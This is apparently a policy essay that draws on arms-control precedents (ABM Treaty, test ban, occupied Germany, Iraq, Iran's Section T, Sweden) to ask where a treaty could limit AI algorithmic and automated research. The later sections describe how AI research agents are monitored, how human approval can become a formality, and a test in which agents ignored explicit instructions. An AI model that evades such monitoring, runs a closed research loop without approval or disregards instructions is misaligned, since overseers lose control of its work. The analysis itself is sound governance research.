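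The treaty did not define "develop" or say where research stopped. In 1972 Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing that the ban on development began when a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. Work before that point was lawful. He said an important reason for this definition was the difficulty of verifying laboratory work by national technical means. He added that the Soviet negotiators understood the word in the same way.

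Testing also helped to determine what counted as a missile defence. According to the US Department of State's explanation of the treaty, it did not restrict air-defence systems as such, but barred both sides from testing or converting them for use against ballistic missiles. Disputes still arose, and in a letter to President Reagan, the Republican senator Steve Symms (1985) endorsed a colleague's claim that the Soviet Union was using its surface-to-air missiles in this way.

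In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to test space-based defences for its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced a new reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Article II described a missile defence in terms of the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972. An agreed statement attached to the treaty provided for talks if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared. Under the new reading, the parties could therefore develop and test lasers and other novel devices, even in space, but not deploy them.

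Defenders of the older, narrow reading answered that Article II listed the equipment of 1972 as examples, that Article V prohibited the development of all space-based systems, and that the agreed statement concerned fixed systems on land. They also pointed out that the Senate had approved the treaty after hearing this interpretation from officials such as Smith. Their case seems stronger, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same view in 1987 after reviewing the negotiating record. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its programme within the narrow one, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

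The dispute concerned which technologies the treaty covered. Smith's boundary between the laboratory and the test range held up rather well, and the best evidence comes from advocates of the broad reading, who wanted to escape it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* acknowledges that the administration had pursued a vigorous research programme under the narrow reading, mostly design studies and laboratory tests. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which also argues for the broad reading, objects that the narrow one would turn SDI into an "endless, wasteful" research programme, which implies that it would stop development but allow research to continue.

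The boundary still let a patient developer learn a good deal before doing anything unlawful. The ban applied to systems and components, so American officials concluded that they could field-test smaller parts that could not replace a whole component. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001.

### Nuclear weapons: explosions and components

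The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2009), but not the earlier stage of designing a bomb. Scientists can still simulate explosions on supercomputers and carry out subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

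A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gases, so distant instruments can detect it. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty registered all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Very small explosions may go undetected, and American officials have accused Russia of conducting some. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

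A test ban works by making states less confident in new warheads. A state may design one but will hesitate to depend on it if nobody has ever seen it explode. The ban constrains newcomers more than states that have already tested. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests before it stopped in 1992 and can check its simulations against those results, while a newcomer has no such records. Not every design needs a test, however, since the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of a type that nobody had exploded before.

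The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, begins its prohibition at an earlier stage for states without nuclear weapons. Under Article II, they promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such weapons. In 1968 William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate how the US government interpreted "manufacture". He said that no comprehensive definition was possible and gave examples, now known as the Foster criteria. Building an experimental or prototype device would be a violation, and so would making components that had no use except in a bomb. Facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a bomb would also be evidence of a violation. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme under inspection would not be a violation.

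Foster's examples leave it unclear whether designing a weapon on paper is a violation. Investigators could cite warhead calculations as evidence of purpose, but the examples do not mention calculations as violations in themselves. The criteria are also an American reading that other parties never formally adopted. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials of the time warned that a country could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. Henry Sokolski, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, argues that the treaty as currently interpreted hardly deserves support as a barrier to proliferation. The treaty remains in force with about 190 parties, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

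### Beginning where the evidence begins

Negotiators have tended to begin a prohibition at the first stage where a violation would produce evidence. The ABM Treaty's negotiators did so deliberately, if Smith's account is right. The test ban depends on an event that instruments can detect, and Foster's criteria rely mostly on objects that an inspector could find. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, because it bans development, which a small team can do in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Governments accepted the risk of undetected violations because they thought germ weapons were of little use. This is a tendency and not a rule, since the sample is only four treaties and Smith is the only one of these negotiators who said outright that observability influenced where the line was drawn.

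Drafters of an AI commitment would therefore look for the algorithmic equivalent of a field test. The table compares the stages of work on a new training method with those of a weapons programme.

| Work on a training method | Nearest stage for a weapon | What an outsider might observe |
|---|---|---|
| An idea and some code | Design on paper | Almost nothing, unless somebody talks |
| A small experiment on a few chips | Laboratory test | Computing that looks like any other |
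| Several runs of increasing size | Field tests of small parts | Repeated use of a cluster, if somebody meters it |
| A large validation run | Field test of a prototype | Many chips and much electricity, but not the method |
| Use in a released model | Production and deployment | What the model can do and what it costs, but seldom how it was trained |

The large validation run is the closest match. Developers carry one out before committing months of computing, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The run also needs equipment that inspectors can count. But unlike a missile test, which is recognizable as a test, heavy computing does not reveal whether the run is research, let alone which method the developer is trying. The developer would have to disclose the method, as the approved-methods list in Scher and colleagues' draft requires for large runs. That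 list is the draft's closest equivalent to Smith's line.

A prohibition that began only when a developer released a model using the banned algorithm would be easier to announce but much less useful. By then the developer would already have the trained model, and a government could avoid the rule by keeping the model for its own agencies.

### When the small experiment is enough

The comparison with a field test fails where it matters most for a research ban, because a training method has no production stage. After a laboratory demonstration of a missile interceptor, a government still needs years of engineering, testing and production before it can defend anything. Once a training method works, it is a few pages of mathematics or code that anyone who has it can copy for free.

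A new method may work at very small scale. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" tested its optimiser on handwritten digits, film reviews and small photographs, and OpenAI later used the optimiser to train GPT-3. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, trained the larger version of its translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. A treaty whose prohibition began at a large validation run would have allowed both projects, and both methods would have been public before anyone reached the prohibited stage.

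Large tests still matter because many promising ideas fail when developers scale them up. A prohibition at this stage might therefore work somewhat like a nuclear test ban, by leaving states with methods they do not fully trust. The effect would probably be weaker, because a developer can skip the validation run and use the real training run as the test. If the new method is faulty, the developer sees the errors stop falling, halts the run and returns to the old method, whereas a government with a faulty warhead may discover the fault only in a war. A ban on large tests would also favour laboratories with records of many earlier large runs, which could predict more from small runs, much as the established nuclear powers can with their simulations.

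A prohibition that begins at the large validation run would also add little to a limit on computing, because an agreement that caps training runs already stops that run. The ABM Treaty could leave laboratory research unrestricted because that research never produced a missile defence by itself. In AI, unobserved laboratory research weakens the cap by reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability.

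To prevent that erosion, the parties would have to ban even small experiments and accept that they could rarely detect one. Governments took a similar risk with biological weapons, which they believed they could do without, but few of them think they can do without better AI.

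## Examining cases in which weapons research was forbidden

Arms-control treaties mostly do not restrict research, but governments have forbidden it a few times. The victors banned it in Germany after 1945 and in Iraq after 1991. In 2015 Iran accepted a ban on certain kinds of design work in return for sanctions relief. The US Congress and the Swedish government each voluntarily restricted their own weapon designers.

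### Occupied Germany

After Germany's surrender, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed it jointly through the Allied Control Council. On 29 April 1946, their commanders signed Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which was meant to prevent weapons research in Germany while allowing peaceful research to continue.

The law treated applied and fundamental research differently. The Control Council defined applied research broadly, to include pilot plants, field trials of new devices and attempts to improve a known manufacturing process. It banned all applied research that was mainly military, as well as applied research on the nine subjects in Schedule A, which included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, shipbuilding, radar and the electronic coding of messages. For the subjects in Schedule B, which included broadcasting equipment, ball bearings and synthetic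 rubber, a laboratory needed written permission from the commander of its occupation zone.

Fundamental research meant exploratory work to discover new knowledge. It stayed legal unless it was mainly military or needed installations so large or specialised that they would also be valuable for military work. An aerodynamicist could therefore study the equations of airflow after notifying the zone commander, but probably could not use a large wind tunnel. A limit on computing similarly restricts the equipment researchers can use without restricting the ideas they can study.

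Later in 1946, the American occupation authority, OMGUS, explained the reasoning in *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*. It said that fundamental research was difficult to control and was not menacing in itself as long as it stayed in the laboratory. The controls were meant to stop discoveries from reaching the testing stage. In 1972, Gerard Smith gave the Senate much the same account of the ABM Treaty.

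The historian Thomas Stamm-Kuhlmann traces this approach to the British in *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*. British experts thought it impossible to monitor all German research and feared that an attempt "would tend to defeat its own object". A cabinet paper of November 1945 proposed instead to control a list of dangerous fields and leave the rest alone. One British official wanted to bar military scientists from all scientific work, because he thought they would keep up their skills on peaceful inventions and return to military work as soon as the occupiers left. The law did not go that far, and past weapons work alone was not grounds for dismissal.

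In occupied Germany, only authorised establishments could do research. Every four months, each had to send the zone commander a technical report with enough data for a competent reader to verify the results. The Control Council also required the title, scope, possible uses, cost, funding and person in charge of every project. Laboratories had to register their staff and open their accounts on demand, and the commander could send inspectors. Offenders faced up to fifteen years' hard labour or, in serious cases, death or hard labour for life. The monitoring lasted until 1955 and reached university physics institutes and large firms such as Bayer, according to *Records relating to the monitoring of industry and research in West Germany*, an archive entry from the American Institute of Physics.

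These rules produced a lot of paperwork. The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951), an inventory of the reports that laboratories in the American zone filed for 1946 to 1948, runs to almost 500 pages. It includes a woman in Berlin who made fingernail preparations and an institute for papyrus research with one botanist. Reading reports like these left officials less time to look for rocket research, and OMGUS conceded that the controls would only work if the people granting licences were experienced and diligent. The CIA's library also held a complete set of the reports, including a personal form on each scientist. A state that agreed to similar reporting today would have to assume that its rivals' intelligence services would see everything it reported.

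The law was only part of the reason Germany did not rearm under the occupation. Foreign armies also held the country, and many German weapons experts were building rockets and jet fighters for the victors, who objected only to Germany having this research.

German scientists also remained interested in the restricted research. The German Aerospace Center's *Resourceful post-World War II research under Allied control* describes how aeronautics researchers found creative ways to continue in applied science. According to the American Institute of Physics, the physicist Werner Heisenberg campaigned against the ban on fission research and wanted Germany to be ready to build reactors as soon as the Allies lifted it.

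The controls weakened as West Germany regained its independence. The occupation terms still reserved Allied powers over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research" (Federal Register, 1949). But a July 1951 letter from the American embassy in London reports that a Professor Norman was worried about what would happen after a peace treaty, since the new West German constitution guaranteed freedom of research (CIA, 1951). In 1955 West Germany became sovereign in exchange for contributing troops to NATO, and the board that supervised research closed. Stamm-Kuhlmann writes that nobody could then prevent former weapons researchers from returning to many of their old projects. Only the nuclear restrictions remained on paper, until 1 January 1960, according to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*.

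In October 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, but the promise did not cover research.

### Iraq after 1991

In Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, the United Nations Security Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, together with all related "research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". It also had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons or any related research facilities. A new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear one.

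Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while guards fired into the air. In August the UN Security Council passed Resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to "halt all nuclear activities of any kind", apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. It also demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle that inspectors wanted to see. The ban was so broad that nobody had to decide whether a given nuclear experiment was peaceful. Few governments would voluntarily accept such a ban, and an equally broad ban on AI research would mean giving up most of the field.

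Documents provided the best evidence of weapons research. In September 1991 a team led by David Kay, an American working for the IAEA, found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers. Satellite photographs could have shown the buildings but would have revealed little of the design work inside them.

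The biological programme took much longer to uncover. Iraq admitted only to a small amount of defensive research and described Al Hakam, its main production site, as an animal-feed plant. UNSCOM inspectors visited the site but could not prove otherwise. They made progress when they learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm. The inspectors had needed more than four years to get this far, even though Iraq had been defeated and they had a legal right to enter any building.

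UNSCOM and the IAEA also set up long-term monitoring, which Iraq accepted only in November 1993. They installed cameras and sensors, tagged equipment with both civilian and military uses, and made repeated visits. The monitoring lasted until December 1998, when the inspectors withdrew shortly before American and British air strikes. Inspectors returned in November 2002 for a few months.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed its scientists. Its 2004 report, under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons left. The inspections had therefore worked much better than the governments that invaded Iraq believed.

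Most of what the inspectors missed was small. The Survey Group learned that Iraq's intelligence service had kept undeclared laboratories between 1991 and 2003 to study poisons, mainly for its own operations. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on uranium centrifuges, had buried drawings and sample parts in his garden and gave them to American officials in 2003. Overlooking the drawings mattered little because Iraq would also have needed a large plant to make a bomb. Overlooking an AI training method would matter more, since using it requires no factory.

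Iraq also struggled to persuade inspectors when it was telling the truth, because it had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and could not produce convincing records of it. Any state that has conducted secret research will find it hard to prove that it has stopped, since stopping may leave no evidence.

The Council could insist on all this because Iraq had lost a war, could not freely sell its oil until it complied, and faced further bombing if it refused. Even so, the Council's unity weakened during the 1990s. The Council ended the restrictions in December 2010 with Resolution 1957.

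### Iran and Section T

The most relevant precedent for a ban on calculations is the nuclear agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. In Section T of Annex I, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use "computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The section also covers explosive-driven neutron sources, systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, and special cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions.

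Section T allows exceptions for the detonation systems and the diagnostic equipment, which have conventional uses. Iran could apply to a joint commission of the parties to use them under monitoring. Section T allows no exception for the computer models, probably because a program that simulates a nuclear explosive has few innocent uses. The definition is narrow and fairly easy to understand, but someone drafting an AI agreement could not easily copy it because almost any training method has peaceful uses.

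The parties disagreed about whether the IAEA could check compliance with Section T. The section does not require Iran to declare its computers or explosives laboratories, and the only monitoring it mentions is for approved exceptions. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, told Reuters that the agency's tools for this section were limited and asked the parties to clarify it. Russia maintained that the agency had no mandate to verify the section. The United States and others answered that inspectors could use the agreement's general procedure for visiting suspicious sites, which covered activities inconsistent with the agreement and could take up to 24 days. Later that year the agency said it was verifying Section T along with Iran's other commitments.

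The American reading seems better supported by the text, but the argument was partly irrelevant because a right of access helps only when somebody knows which building to visit. Explosives tests need a site and leave traces, whereas a simulation can run on an ordinary computer, and its owner can delete it long before 24 days have passed.

The IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that evidence of weapons modelling often comes from national intelligence agencies. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It relied heavily on intelligence from member states and reached this conclusion six years after the last of the work. Axios reported in 2024 that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining signs of new computer modelling by Iranian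 scientists, though the purpose of the modelling was unclear.

Section T has no expiry date, unlike many of the agreement's other limits, but it lasted no longer than the agreement itself. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran stopped applying the agreement's additional monitoring in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Israel killed several nuclear scientists. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September. On 18 October 2025, Iran declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the agreement's restrictions.

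### The United States and small warheads

In 1991 two analysts at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, publicly proposed very small nuclear weapons for use against regional enemies. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse feared that such weapons would make nuclear war easier to start. Their provision became section 3136 of the defence authorisation act of November 1993. It forbade the Secretary of Energy, who oversees the weapons laboratories, to conduct "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

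The rule's yield threshold was clear. A designer could work on a six-kiloton warhead but not a four-kiloton one, and existing low-yield weapons stayed in service because they had already entered production. The words "could lead to" were much less clear, because almost any study of how a small warhead behaves could lead to production if somebody later decided to build one.

The exceptions made it harder to tell permitted research from forbidden research. The laboratories could still design a test device of under five kilotons, modify existing weapons for safety or reliability, and do research to address proliferation. A physicist could legally study a crude four-kiloton bomb that terrorists might build, but would probably have broken the law by using the same equations to design a four-kiloton bomb for the US Air Force. The two projects differed in their purpose and in how far the work went,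 and the people best placed to judge both were in the laboratories. Congress controlled the budget and could question officials, but no foreign government had a right to inspect the work.

In 2003, the George W. Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the ban, arguing that designers could not explore ideas without worrying about the law. Opponents replied that research creates pressure to build and that the request would encourage other countries to want small weapons too. Both sides evidently thought the ban had some effect, which is modest evidence that it did.

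Congress repealed the ban in November 2003 and replaced it with a different one. The laboratories could now do research on low-yield weapons, but the Secretary could not begin engineering development without specific authorisation from Congress. This moved the limit from a stage where it was unclear what was forbidden to one already established in the weapons programme, with its own budget and paperwork.

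In 2018 Congress authorised the W76-2, a low-yield version of a submarine-launched warhead, and the Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed it. Outside estimates put its yield at about five kilotons or slightly more, so the 1993 ban might not have covered it.

### Sweden's protection research

Sweden's National Defence Research Institute (FOA) began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. By the late 1950s the armed forces wanted a bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were split. In 1958 the government refused to fund research aimed at building a bomb but let FOA do "protection research" on how to defend the country against a nuclear attack.

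The two kinds of research overlapped heavily. FOA argued that its scientists had to know how bombs worked to predict what one would do to a Swedish city or an armoured brigade. They studied plutonium, the physics of chain reactions and the explosives that compress a bomb's core. The government was not wholly opposed, because protection research supported its policy of "freedom of action", which meant postponing the decision without losing the ability to build a weapon later. Meanwhile, Sweden's civilian reactor programme used natural uranium and heavy water, a design that could also have supplied plutonium for weapons.

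Military and political interest in a Swedish nuclear bomb faded during the 1960s. Nuclear weapons would have taken money from conventional forces, and Sweden had become an active supporter of disarmament. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and FOA, its defence research institute, had ended its last design-related work by 1972.

In 1985 the Swedish magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that FOA had secretly gone on designing a bomb. A government inquiry in 1987 largely cleared the institute. The historian Thomas Jonter later studied the declassified files for *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) and concluded that FOA had exceeded its instructions in at least a couple of instances. The inquiry and Jonter were both judging a single institute in their own country, many years afterwards and with access to the archives, yet they reached different conclusions, and a foreign inspector would have had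 much less evidence to work with.

Sweden's example matters for AI because forbidden AI research could also easily be described as defensive. A laboratory might build a more capable model to test safeguards against such models, or study a forbidden training method to recognise it in someone else's data centre. Some of that work would be sincere and useful. It would also keep a team in practice, as protection research did in Sweden.

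### Which cases resemble a bargain between major powers

| Case | Research covered | Who checked | What got past the ban | How the commitment arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1946–1955 | Military research and listed applied subjects | Occupation authorities, through licences, reports and visits | Expertise survived, partly in peaceful work | Imposed by occupying armies |
| Iraq, 1991–2010 | Work on banned weapons and nearly all nuclear activity | UN and IAEA inspectors with access to any site | Small poison laboratories and buried centrifuge drawings | Imposed after defeat, under sanctions |
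| Iran, from 2015 | Bomb simulations and some explosives work | The IAEA, with its authority in dispute | Unknown, since a simulation leaves little trace | Negotiated under sanctions |
| United States, 1993–2003 | Research that could lead to a new warhead below five kilotons | Congress | No clear case, but a vague boundary | Chosen by its own legislature |
| Sweden, 1958–1972 | Research aimed at building a bomb | Its own government | Design studies under a defensive label | Chosen by its own government |

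The German and Iraqi cases show roughly the most that inspectors can find, because neither country could refuse them. No major power would give a rival's inspectors that kind of access to its laboratories, so negotiators should expect inspectors under an AI agreement between such powers to miss more than UNSCOM did.

Section T is closer in form, because Iran and six other governments negotiated its wording and it covered calculations as well as objects. But it restricted only Iran, while five of the other six governments had nuclear weapons and continued to simulate them. Iran accepted the ban in return for sanctions relief, and lost most of its reason to accept it when that relief ended.

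The American and Swedish cases are the most relevant to whether a capable state can restrain its own scientists. Both governments did so to some extent without a foreign inspector, and for their own reasons. But a rival could not have relied much on either restriction, because Congress repealed its ban by an ordinary vote and Sweden designed its policy to keep the option of a bomb open.

None of the five cases involved two rivals giving up the same research and checking on each other. The restrictions that followed also tended to apply to stages after research. West Germany, once it could bargain, promised not to manufacture certain weapons. Congress moved its restriction from research to engineering development, and Sweden joined a treaty against manufacture. Two major powers negotiating as equals would probably also end up restricting a later stage, unless each valued the other's restraint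 in research more than its own freedom to continue.

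## Setting limits on research done by AI systems

All five of those restrictions applied to human scientists, whom officials could license, question or dismiss. AI systems now do part of the research that an AI treaty would restrict. Instead of giving up algorithmic research, a state could promise to limit how much of it AI systems do, while leaving its human researchers free to continue.

### One round of automated research

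In automated AI research, AI systems choose, carry out or evaluate a substantial part of the work. These systems are usually agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so they can work through a long task without instructions at every step.

A round of AI-run research starts when an agent looks at where the current model fails and proposes a change, such as a different mix of training data. The agent writes the code and runs experiments, typically by training small models with and without the change. A person or another agent then judges whether the improvement is real and likely to hold at a larger scale. If so, the developer uses the change when training the next model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar cycle of diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and incorporation, and adds that a system might also revise how it selects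 improvements.

The process is recursive if the successor then does the next round better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this does not require a single program to rewrite itself, because the loop can run through agents, people, automated tests and data centres. But the improvements from one round must add to the capacity for the next, and AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that they do.

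Published experiments have been modest. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which tried different training techniques over four rounds to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. It used the results to change its approach to the next experiments. The model's test scores rose slightly.

### Where a rule could interrupt the loop

A treaty could require a person to approve some of what AI agents do, but not every action. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company analysed more than a billion decisions the agents made that month, which is over 370 decisions a second. Software screens the agents' actions before they take effect and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A separate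 system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them.

Human approval would therefore have to apply to rarer events, such as the start of a large experiment or the training of a successor. Training a successor is easier to police because it needs a large cluster and somebody already has to commit the money. But approval can become a formality. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so a laboratory in a hurry has a reason to sign off without a proper review. Inspectors could check for this by asking how often reviewers refuse.

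A cap on the computing spent on running AI agents would make more sense than a cap on their number, because one agent can start others and an agent on faster chips does more in a day. But a better model would do more research with the same computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the labour of AI researchers as the computing used to run them multiplied by a factor for the model's quality. On the figures it cites, one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index is equivalent to having 16 to 35% more agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which would be equivalent to having somewhere between 11 and 120 times as many agents. These figures rest on a 2023 study and are very uncertain, but a cap designed for one generation of models would probably be far too loose for the next.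 The cap would work better as part of a halt that also froze the models.

A cap would also fall disproportionately on safety research unless it exempted that work. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 12% of the computing for Anthropic's AI-driven research and development, compared with 6% of the computing for all its AI research and development. An exemption would raise the same problem as Sweden's "protection research".

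The most direct rule would forbid a closed research loop, in which AI agents pick the problem, run the experiments, judge the results and begin the next round without a person making any of the decisions. Ordinary programming help would stay legal. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough for research to fall outside the ban.

### Levels and definitions

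"Recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost any technology in human history. They read Anthropic's June 2026 essay as reserving the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Fortune (2026) uses it in a sense between these two, for AI systems that take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors.

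The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on this problem in 2026 with a grant of $875,000. In its announcement, the institute says there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improving behaviour should lead to closer monitoring. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can assist a programmer in one laboratory and run the whole research cycle in another. A rule about configurations would regulate how a laboratory divides work between people and AI systems, which an inspector can learn only from inside the laboratory.

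Researchers in China proposed a five-level scale in September 2026, in a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. At the lowest levels, people lead the system's development. At higher levels, the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and at the fifth level it improves the way it improves itself.

The middle of the scale would make a poor legal boundary. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which is about robot skills, places its own system on the first three levels of what appears to be the same scale, citing Duan and colleagues. The system's underlying AI model never changes, so a ban starting at level three would cover a robotics project that does nothing to advance frontier models. Drafters would also have to choose and defend a point on a continuum. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover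 of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

AI companies' safety policies are mostly based on what a model could do. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), concerns the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". This wording has the usual difficulty of definitions by effect, but it covers a model that greatly speeds up human researchers without replacing any of them.

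### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic published a more detailed measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all on its own. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

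Anthropic reports these figures about itself. It built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings, according to its post. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) lists the index as one of three measures the company published together, alongside its oversight of agents and its use of computing. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check some of its claims. A treaty could not rely on an index that the regulated company calculates, but inspectors with access to the same records could make their own ratings.

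OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, saying that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. The chart measures how much researchers used the agents and is little evidence of how much they benefited.

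Outside readers have criticised such evidence before. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind that conclusion, and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's reported productivity gains were probably legitimate, but that the company was also promoting itself to investors.

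### What outside tests have found

The most relevant independent test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

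The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats and carried on. Both agents spent less than half of the budget for running the model and ignored explicit instructions about paper length. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

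Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged these limits and planned further runs with newer models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the result, which describes the models of mid-2026, may already be out of date.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's index. A person who gives Claude a well-defined task and supervises it is working at AL4, and most of a laboratory's work may consist of such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, tested agents on questions that nobody had broken down for them. If a rule reserved choosing problems and judging results for people, a laboratory would lose little by following it as long as agents do both badly. It would lose much more once agents did them well, and the pressure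 to abandon the rule would then be greatest.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

*return to research* × *research effort gained per point of capability* × *capability gained from better algorithms* > 1

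The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by about 6.5 index points each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. Each extra point on the index therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The engineers would have had to report a more than ninefold gain to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average for the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

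Even if the product is below the threshold of 1, the loop could still erode a treaty's cap on computing. The calculation holds chips and staff constant, much as a cap would, and a product below 1 means that progress under the cap slows over time but does not stop.

### The sceptics and the calls for limits

Many researchers doubt that a self-improvement loop exists. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He said that self-improving programs are decades old, and that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) argues that people still have to decide which part of the code an AI should improve and check its output line by line. According to the newsletter Turing Post,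 the question remains open until someone shows that the gains from one round of improvement make the next round more effective.

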